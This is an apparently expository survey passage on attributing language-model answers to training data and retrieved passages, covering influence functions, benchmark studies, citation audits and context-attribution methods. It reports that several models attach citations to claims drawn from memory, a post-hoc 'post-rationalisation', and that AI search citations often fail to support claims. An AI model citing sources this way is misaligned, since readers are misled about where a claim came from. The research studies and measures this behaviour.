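The absence of a match is weaker evidence still, because a model can restate a document in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match into short pieces that many files share, so the tool no longer ranks the true source first. For excerpts of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a method that compares sets of small fragments. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and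 colleagues (2025) traced over 26,000 answers about moral dilemmas and found that only about 3% of the text overlapped word for word with training data. They conclude that the models generalise instead of copying. That may be right, but a model that paraphrased a single essay would also show little overlap.

### What an influence function estimates

The most direct way to find out whether a document affected an answer is to retrain the model without it. Nobody can do this for each of billions of documents. Influence functions, which researchers adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result of retraining from a single trained model.

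Let L(z, θ) be the loss, or prediction error, on text z of a model with weights θ. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(z_j,\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z,\theta)\right]$$

At the lowest point, the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of slopes with one entry per weight, so

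$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \nabla L(z_j,\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing the example altogether means setting ε to −1/N. If q is the query, meaning the question together with the answer under study, the chain rule gives

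$$L(q)_{\text{without } z} - L(q)_{\text{with } z} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The first gradient describes which weight changes would make the answer more or less probable, and the last describes how training on the example changes the weights. The inverse curvature between them allows larger changes in directions where the rest of the training data hardly constrains the weights. A positive result means the answer would be less probable if the model had not been trained on the example.

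A toy model with a single weight illustrates the estimate's accuracy. The model predicts the same number every time, its loss is half the squared error, and its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best weight is their average, 3, and the curvature is 1. If the query is the number 5, its gradient is 3 − 5 = −2, and the gradient for the training number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 raises the query's loss by (−2)(−3)/4 = 1.5. Removing it actually lowers the average to 2 and raises the loss from 2 to 4.5, an increase of 2.5.

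With 100 copies of each number, the formula predicts that removing one copy of the 6 raises the loss by 0.0150, and the true increase is 0.0151. The estimate is now very accurate, but the effect is tiny because 99 copies remain. The same happens with facts that appear in many documents, such as the moon's diameter.

Language models violate most of the assumptions behind the formula. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. The loss surface also has flat directions, where the inverse of H does not exist, and directions that curve downwards. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual fixes make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of the result of retraining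 without it.

The retraining question also has weaknesses. Two training runs on the same text differ by chance, which can hide the effect of one document, and removing documents one at a time misses their combined effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) adds that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture are three different changes, so estimating the effect of one reveals little about the effects of the others.

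There is also the cost. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

### The first search of a full corpus

Chang and colleagues were the first to run such a method on an entire corpus at the scale of real pretraining. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, then scored every passage against thousands of factual queries.

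TrackStar computes a gradient for each passage and divides every entry by its typical size during training. It then compresses the billions of entries to 65,536 by random projection, applies an approximate curvature correction and scales the result to length 1. The influence score is the cosine between the passage's compressed gradient and the query's, the same calculation that embedding search uses. Scaling to length 1 was essential because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients and would otherwise rank highest. The compressed gradients filled 87 terabytes.

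The researchers measured how often the top ten passages included one that states the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed.

| Method | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Embeddings (shared meaning) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
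| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | +2.11% |

In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those that correctly state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

The two measures give different results partly because a model can answer correctly without having learned the fact. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a different man, Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital. For a query about a Dutch writer's native language, the most influential passage included the writer's birthplace, Amsterdam. Overall, 62% of the influential passages contained at least part of the answer, which may be enough to make that answer more likely in general.

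Another cause is that a model learns little from text that repeats what it already knows. If it learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, a sentence with that fact produces almost no gradient by the end. The top-ranked passage for the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country was a listing for an Amsterdam orchestra. The same problem affects the test used to evaluate the method, since one more training step on a thoroughly learned sentence will change little even if the model originally learned the fact from that sentence. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adds a stricter check by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining the model from scratch.

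Some results are simply noise. The top passage for the city where Cadillac began was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

The method can still be useful for studying errors. For 28.5% of the answers marked wrong, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because the question had a second correct answer that wasn't in the test's answer key. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the answer key listed "comedian".

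### A test with known sources

Chang and colleagues could not determine which passages had taught their model a fact. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues built a test where these passages were known. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported particular facts. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have caused the first model's correct answers to those queries, so a good tracing method should rank them near the top.

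| What the model had learned | Best share of top-ten sentences that came from the right set |
|---|---|
| "There are few", but not "there are all" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

These shares are far above chance, because the right sentences were a small part of the five million the researchers searched. But most of the sentences ranked most influential for a fact did not contain both halves of it. With a method called K-FAC, 66% of the top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. Also, 22% were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." This probably happens because every gradient is scaled to the same length, which lets a single name dominate a very short text.

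The Wikipedia model had learned 20.5% of the facts for which its corpus held at least ten supporting sentences. The model retrained without those sentences still got 17.3% of these facts right. It lost 261 facts but gained others. With Warsaw gone from the corpus, for example, the retrained model could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, which the first model had got wrong. A document about one country can therefore affect an answer about another, and no text search would find that document.

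Sindlinger and colleagues found that BM25 was worse than influence at tracing facts, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found. Most of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each sentence by its score for the true statement minus its score for a false one. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", BM25's points for "Paris" cancel, so any sentence that mentions France scores well. BM25 did much better when they ranked by the true statement alone. The models were also small, and the team trained each one only once, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the facts that appeared or disappeared.

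### Signals lost in the average

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) studied why influence methods miss documents that plainly state a fact. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on invented facts, so the model could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents. Some facts stated that a made-up function always returns the same value. They varied the number of documents per fact, and in some tests added distractors, which used the wording of the test question but described another function.

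When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of true sources recovered fell from about 90% to under 10% for a method called TRAK, and from 70% to 45% for another called EK-FAC. Adding distractors brought TRAK's share close to zero. BM25, which matches keywords, did well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

The researchers traced the failures to two habits in how these methods compute scores. One is averaging over all the tokens in a document, when only a few state the fact. The other is the standard loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Its gradient is related to that of an alternative, the negative log-odds:

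$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01. The tokens that the model has learned best, including the ones that state the fact, therefore contribute almost nothing to the standard gradient. Chang and colleagues suspected this problem in the Munich example.

Yu and colleagues switched the loss to log-odds and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the true sources without these changes. Keeping only the top tokens raised that to 30%, switching the loss alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Averaged over all the tests, the methods improved by between 35 and 72 percentage points, with TrackStar improving the least.

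They then ran a harder test on an existing set of real facts, in which they removed the highest-ranked training documents, trained the model again and measured how far accuracy fell. With the new loss, the largest drop for TRAK rose from 8% to 40%. With both changes, the largest drop for EK-FAC rose from 30% to 46%. So part of the gap between the documents that state a fact and those that influence an answer seems to come from the estimator rather than from how models learn. It is less certain whether the same changes would help in a full pretraining corpus, because these tests used fine-tuning and single-token answers.

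### Following the training run

Some methods avoid the assumption of a finished, perfectly trained model by following the training run itself. They ask what would have happened if the developers had left example z out of one training step, t*, and repeated everything else exactly. This removes the chance differences between runs, though it also makes the question narrower, because a page that appears seven times in the training mix gets seven separate scores. The standard estimate is

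$$\Delta L(q) \approx \eta_{t^*}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta_t H_t\big)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*})$$

The gradient on the right was computed when the model trained on the example. Multiplying it by the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, gives the initial difference in the weights. Each factor in the square brackets accounts for how one later training step changes that difference, and the gradient on the left converts the final difference into a change in the query's loss.

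*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) compared such estimates with actual retraining and found that assuming the wrong training algorithm causes a large error. The formula above fits plain gradient descent, but developers almost always use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. The paper derives a version for AdamW. The table shows how well each version's ranking of examples agreed with the ranking from retraining, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

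| Model | Learning rate | Standard formula | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from approximating each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps that follow the example. Pretraining can take more than 100,000 steps, usually at higher learning rates than fine-tuning, so scores for documents that the model read early in pretraining are likely to be much less accurate than those in the table.

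### Deleting influential examples, or rewriting them

If influence scores identify causes, deleting the highest-scoring examples should weaken the behaviour and giving them extra weight should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They changed 2.5% of the example conversations used for fine-tuning and looked mainly at whether a model's reply acknowledged that a question had no known answer. Deletion and extra weight had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and increasing the weight further did not help.

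The researchers then rewrote only the answers, so that the assistant either declined to answer or answered regardless. This changed the models' behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2's scores on a standard test, where a higher score means safer behaviour. The unchanged model scored 0.841. The chosen examples are those that, according to their influence scores, would strengthen refusal.

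| Change | Examples chosen by influence | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting random examples did more harm than deleting the supposedly important ones, and doubling the important ones lowered the score. Small differences may be due to chance, but the difference in the last row is too large for that. Influence seems to find examples about the right subject. This makes them useful for teaching the model something new, but it doesn't show that their original answers produced the behaviour.

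Yu and colleagues did get large effects from deletion, but they traced individual facts, which may each depend on a few documents. A habit such as refusing probably depends on thousands of examples, as well as on pretraining, so the remaining examples make up for the deleted ones.

Deleting whole documents may also be too imprecise. Matlin and colleagues recount an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on a small model that sometimes wrote toxic text. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Penalising particular tokens during pretraining instead, about 2% of the total, reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level. As in Yu and colleagues' tests, the signal was concentrated in a few tokens and was lost when averaged over the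 whole document.

### Counting what comes next

Many answers have no single source, because the model has learned a pattern from thousands of documents. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compares a model's predictions with simple counts from the whole corpus:

$$p_{\text{corpus}}(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\text{times the text occurs followed by that token}}{\text{times the text occurs}}$$

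A model with unlimited capacity that trained until its loss could fall no further would give exactly these probabilities. Suppose "Claude Shannon was born in" occurs 200 times, followed by "Petoskey" 90 times, by "1916" 80 times and by something else 30 times. The counts give 45%, 40% and 15%. If the model gives 55%, 35% and 10%, the distance between the two is half the sum of the differences, or 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. (These numbers are invented.)

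Izzo made this comparison for the Pythia models, whose training text is public, using strings of up to 64 tokens chosen to include both common and rare ones. For 20% of the strings, the distance was at most 0.0056, so the counts almost completely explain the prediction. Many of these strings were templates and computer code that appear many times in the corpus with the same continuation.

For the other strings, the gap between the models' probabilities and the counts ranged up to complete disagreement. Some of the largest gaps involve text that occurs only once or twice, where the count gives the one continuation a probability of 100% and the model reasonably gives some probability to others. More surprisingly, the models also matched the counts poorly on some very common strings that can continue in many ways. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the gap was larger for common strings with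 more varied continuations in the training text (a correlation of 0.81). When a model divides its probability among several answers, those probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how often each answer occurs in its training text.

Izzo also compared models that other researchers had trained on the same corpus with different random starts and orderings. Two runs of the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, differed from each other more than they differed from the counts. Larger models were more consistent. The variation between runs is one reason to be wary of leave-one-out experiments on very small models.

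Counting works only if the exact text of the model's context occurs in the corpus. A chatbot's context almost never occurs there, because it includes a system prompt and the user's own words. The study also covers only pretrained models, before post-training has changed their probabilities.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

Developers could also train a model to cite the documents it learned from, without any search. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cite Pretrain*. They gave Qwen2.5 models more pretraining on documents with titles, then trained them on examples of answers with citations. When the model writes a citation, the software allows only titles that exist in the corpus.

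Putting the title at the end of each document hardly worked. The researchers then had other models write questions and answers about the documents. Some questions asked what a named document says, and others asked for an answer with its sources. This added seven times as much text as the original documents. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were right.

| Source of the questions | Title at the end of each document | With added questions and answers |
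|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| General web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Merely repeating the documents in training made the model better at recognising them but no better at citing them. After extra passes, it could name the title of 75% of the documents when given the full text, up from 27%. When given a question and its own answer, it named the right title 6% of the time, slightly less often than before. GPT-4.1, which did not have this training, rated its own answers to the science questions 93 out of 100 for accuracy on average, but it cited none of the right papers. It cited the right title 23% of the time on Wikipedia questions, where the title is often just the name of the subject.

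A correct citation of this kind doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from the cited document. Training rewards the model for naming a document that supports the answer, but the model may have learned a fact in Wikipedia from many other pages. The invented documents are the exception, because the model could have learned their contents only from them and the questions written about them. Even for facts from these documents, about three-quarters of the citations were wrong.

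*DebugLM* (2026) sets an easier goal, tracing an answer to a dataset rather than a document. It tags the training data so that the model can identify the dataset behind an answer. Word search can fail at this task when answers are very short, and on one set of test questions BM25 never identified the right dataset.

### When the corpus is secret

All these methods need the training data, which most companies do not publish. Liu and colleagues note that any company that has its model's full training data could offer a tool like OLMoTrace. Outsiders cannot build one for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They can search the web for an answer's wording, but a match shows only that the text exists online, because they don't know whether the developers collected the page or filtered it out. They also cannot count how often each continuation appears in the training data, or retrain the model without a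 particular document.

Downloadable weights help only a little if the training corpus is unpublished. A researcher can compute the gradient for any page, or train the model on it for one step and check whether the answer becomes more likely. Either test measures how training on the page would affect the model now, not whether the page was in the corpus. Without a list of the corpus's documents, the researcher also can't rank the page against them.

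The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training". If a model's summary lists Wikipedia, the model was probably trained on the article on Shannon. The summary would not show how many other pages in the corpus gave his birthplace, or whether that article was among those the developers left out.

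## Tracing a claim to retrieved passages or to memory

When a chatbot searches the web, it usually puts links next to its claims, so a reader can start checking them without access to the training corpus. In the Shannon example, a reader can open the linked Wikipedia article and confirm that it gives the birth date, but this doesn't show that the model got the date there.

### How often cited pages support the claims

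One of the largest checks by journalists is the European Broadcasting Union and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers, judging among other things whether the assistant's sources supported its claims. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity.

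The 31% is a share of answers, not of claims, and it includes answers with no links at all, a fault found mainly in Gemini. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own news pages where possible, which may have led to some odd links. When the Flemish broadcaster VRT asked why the Gulf of Mexico should become the Gulf of America, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages, including one about first-class train seats and a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such links "ceremonial citations".

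Two newer audits of Google's AI Overviews count individual claims. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. They had a language model split the Overviews into 98,020 single-fact claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. In one Overview, for example, the Artemis II mission orbited the Moon, but according to the cited pages it flew around the Moon without entering orbit.

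*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from September 2026, based on 3,611 health questions. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that had a citation, and 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without one. One Overview's advice to a parent was to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

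Both teams studied the same product, so most of the gap between 89% and 57% probably comes from differences in their questions and in how they counted supported claims. Half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport, while Agnoli and colleagues' health questions averaged 44 words and often described complicated situations. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues seem to have checked only the pages attached to each statement. Agnoli and colleagues also divided each Overview into larger units, about 7 statements compared with 13 facts, and a long statement can fail because of one unsupported detail.

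The automatic checker that Agnoli and colleagues used disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements. It was too strict in 16 of those cases, so they corrected the rate upwards. Xu and colleagues' checker made two errors in 100, both from being too lenient. But it could not read YouTube, Facebook and other social media pages, which Overviews cite often, so those pages may have supported some of the 7.0%.

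Whether a source supports a claim is also a separate question from whether the claim is true. Agnoli and colleagues had another model grade the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relation between an Overview's accuracy and how many of its statements were supported by its sources.

### Why a supporting page may not be the source

*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The cited document must be in the context, it must support the statement, and the model must have relied on it when writing the statement. Audits of whether citations support statements test only the second condition.

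A model can easily meet the first two conditions without meeting the third, because a citation usually comes after the claim. The model can then pick whichever page agrees with what it has already written. Abbas and colleagues call this "post-rationalisation", a term they take from a study by Wallat and colleagues.

Albarede and colleagues try to base citations on what the model computes as it writes. They give each retrieved document a short label. As the model writes each token of the answer, their software records the scores the model gives to the labels, even though the model does not write them. The software then combines the scores across each statement and cites the documents whose labels scored highest. The model needs extra training first, because models favour some labels and some positions in the list regardless of content. The method builds on a finding that label scores show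 how relevant a document is to a question. A relevant document may still have had no influence on the answer, so establishing influence would require a separate test in which someone changes the document and checks whether the answer changes.

People outside the AI companies can get direct evidence of where a claim came from by writing the source page themselves. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) does this with a program that puts invented names, phrases or figures into posts as markers, publishes the posts, and checks AI search engines' answers for the markers and for links. A marker that appears in an answer must have come from the post or a copy of it, because the model cannot have memorized a detail that did not exist when it was trained. A missing marker doesn't show that the engine ignored the post, since it may have used the rest and left the marker out. The method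 also can't show where an engine got facts that many pages share, such as Shannon's birth date.

### Deleting passages

Anyone who can run the model can delete part of the context and see whether the answer becomes less likely. This is the usual approach to context attribution, which estimates which parts of the context caused an output. The simplest version, leave-one-out, scores passage i as

$$\text{score}_i = v(N) - v(N \text{ without } i)$$

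N is the full set of passages, and v is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer with those passages in the context. The software feeds the model the original answer each time and multiplies its token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write a new answer and ten passages need only 11 runs.

Suppose two retrieved passages both say that Shannon was born in 1916. The model gives the answer "1916" a probability of 0.90 with both passages, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.20 with neither (these numbers are invented). Deleting either passage lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, so each gets a score of 0.02. Together the passages raised the probability by 0.70, but their scores add up to only 0.04.

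Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with repetition by considering every order in which the passages could have been added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \text{ with } i) - v(S)\big]$$

Here n is the number of passages and S is the set of passages already in the context when passage i is added. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that set comes before i. With two passages, each comes first in one order and second in the other. The first passage added raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.88, a gain of 0.68. The second raises it to 0.90, a gain of 0.02. Each passage's average gain is therefore 0.35.

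| Method | First passage | Second passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The passages' Shapley values always add up to their combined effect on the probability of the answer, here 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Without any passages, the model would still give the answer with probability 0.20, either from memory or by a lucky guess.

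The model may have used only one of the passages even if they get equal credit. It may have copied the year from the first and turned to the second only when the first was missing. That would produce the same four probabilities, and so the same Shapley values. Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they can't distinguish this case (preemption) from one in which the model used both passages (overdetermination).

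They also take a lot of computation, because the exact calculation needs a run for every subset of the passages. Five passages have 32 subsets, and 20 have over a million.

### Estimating credit from random deletions

*ContextCite* (2024) describes a cheaper method that can score single sentences. The software cuts the context into sentences and makes a number of shortened versions, each with a random selection of sentences removed. It runs the model once on each version to get the probability of the original answer, and then fits a simple formula to the results:

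$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The left side is the probability expressed as log-odds. On the right, x_i is 1 if the version kept sentence i and 0 if it did not, b is a constant, and the weight w_i becomes the sentence's score. A procedure called the lasso fits the model to the measured log-odds while penalizing the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but the lasso can find the few that matter if the answer depends on only a few sentences.

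In the example with two passages, the fit without a penalty gives each passage a weight of 1.79, so both get equal credit, as they do with Shapley values. But a sum cannot represent the fact that either passage alone is enough. The fitted formula predicts a probability of 36% with no passage, 77% with one and 95% with both, while the actual probabilities are 20%, 88% and 90%.

The problem gets worse with more copies. Suppose ten sentences all give the year and any one of them is enough. If each sentence has an even chance of removal, a random version has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lacking all ten, so a set of 32 versions has about a 3% chance of including one that does. Without such a version, the answer's probability hardly changes, and all ten sentences get weights near zero. Shapley values would instead give each sentence a tenth of the credit.

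*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation that leave-one-out requires. It scores large blocks of text before single sentences, and it can use a smaller model in place of the one under study. The smaller the substitute, the less closely its scores match those of the original model.

Deleting text can also leave the model with an unnatural prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the prompt's length and treat one token as unknown. Their score for that token is

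$$A = \ln \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt with that token unknown})}$$

The lower probability is an average over all the tokens that could stand in that place, each weighted by the probability the model assigns it there, given the rest of the prompt.

Suppose a passage gives the year of Shannon's birth and the model answers "1916" with a probability of 0.95 (the numbers are again invented). A model that has learned nothing about Shannon gives "1916" a 1% probability of appearing as the year in the passage, and would answer "1916" 1% of the time if the passage had any other year. The average is 0.019 and the score is 3.9. A model that has memorized the year gives "1916" a 90% probability of appearing in the passage, and would still answer "1916" 30% of the time if the passage had another year. The average is then 0.885 and the score is only 0.07.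 A score near zero shows that the token added little to what the model could already predict, but the model may still have copied it.

### Replacing a value with a false one

After a passage is deleted, a model can still give the same answer from another passage or from memory. To distinguish the passages from memory, Abbas and colleagues insert a false value instead. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and ask the question again. If the model now gives the false number, they count the claim as coming from the passages, and if it repeats the original, they count it as coming from memory. They discard cases where the model gives neither, and they exclude questions that contain the number, because the model could read it there.

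Researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 questions each, with five retrieved passages per question. After they changed the passages about the first iPhone, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages. Asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model gave the film's real year, 1977, although the researchers had changed the year in the passages to 1952. It still cited three passages for that answer.

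| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so a reader can't tell from a citation which source a claim came from. The two smallest models often did not use the citation format. The share of claims from memory generally rose with size among the Qwen models, but Llama had a higher share than a Qwen model almost twice as large.

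The first version of this experiment produced much higher rates. It changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could have "2029" in its text. A model that read 2016 in the title was using the context, but the test counted its answer as memory. The researchers found the problem when people checked a sample of the labels and disagreed with 18 of them, 15 for this reason. Changing the titles as well, and excluding numbers that appeared in the question, lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's rate from 18.7% to 8.2% and Llama's from 22.3% to 15.7%. Wallat and colleagues' rates of post-rationalisation range higher, from 12% to 57%, but they used a different test, and their highest figure comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour.

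The corrected rates also depend on how wrong the false number is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only 2 to 5 years, the share from memory was 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. At 18 to 40 years, the distance in the table, it was 8.2% and 13.3%. At 120 to 200 years, it was 16.3% and 17.6%. A model may process the passage but not repeat an absurd date because it is implausible. The same model might well have taken the correct date from the unedited passage. The test therefore partly measures resistance to false information, and the figures for small changes are better estimates of where answers come from.

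In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false number but said it might be wrong. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it gave the year 2029 from the edited passages and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the context. Excluding them would raise the share attributed to memory from 13.3% to 20.0%.

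Three people judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the test's labels, and their majority vote matched the label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, they thought the answer came from memory but the label was context, mostly because the answer included an objection to the passage.

The method covers only claims with a number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. About 70% of the answers in the main question set contained such a claim, but only 16.5% of the answers in a set of longer explanations did. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the rates for today's leading chatbots could be quite different.

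### Finding memory claims without editing the passages

Replacing a value requires asking every question twice, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether methods that need less computation could identify the same claims. They measured each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the context. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

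| What the method measures | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed number, with and without passages | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of particular passages, including leave-one-out | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim (entailment) | 0.51 |

Many citation tests rely on an entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tried four checkers, and none did usefully better than chance at telling claims drawn from retrieved passages from claims drawn from memory. They attribute this to the model picking citations that agree with what it wrote from memory. This explanation is right for ordinary answers, where the page and the model's memory usually contain the same fact, so even a perfect checker would pass both kinds of claim.

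But it doesn't fully explain the result in this experiment. The edits had removed the true number from the passages, so the passage cited for a memory claim never contained the number in the claim, and a careful checker should have detected the mismatch. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the main checker instead gave memory claims higher average support scores than context claims. Part of the failure therefore comes from checkers that fail to detect a wrong number.

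On the same Qwen model, ContextCite scored 0.51 with 64 random deletions per claim, and leave-one-out scored 0.54. A likely reason for these scores is that deleting a passage changes little if another passage or the model's memory can supply the same number.

The best method compares how uncertain the model is about the disputed number with and without the passages. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

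$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A model with no information about Shannon might give 100 possible birth years equal probability, for an entropy of 6.6 bits. If a retrieved passage with the date makes one year nearly certain, the entropy falls by almost 6.6 bits. A model that has memorized the date might give 1916 a probability of 0.97 and three other years 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.24 bits. (These probabilities are invented.) The passage can then lower the entropy by at most 0.24 bits, so a small fall is a sign that the claim came from memory.

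Measuring at the number helps because the other words in the sentence dilute the signal. But in practice, the number to check isn't known in advance. When the researchers scored every number in an answer and used the most suspicious score, the detector's AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

With the passages in the context, the model's confidence in the number could not alone show whether the number came from them or from memory. A passage that states the date makes a model confident whether or not it could produce the date without the passage. The only useful information came from what the model would have output without the passages.

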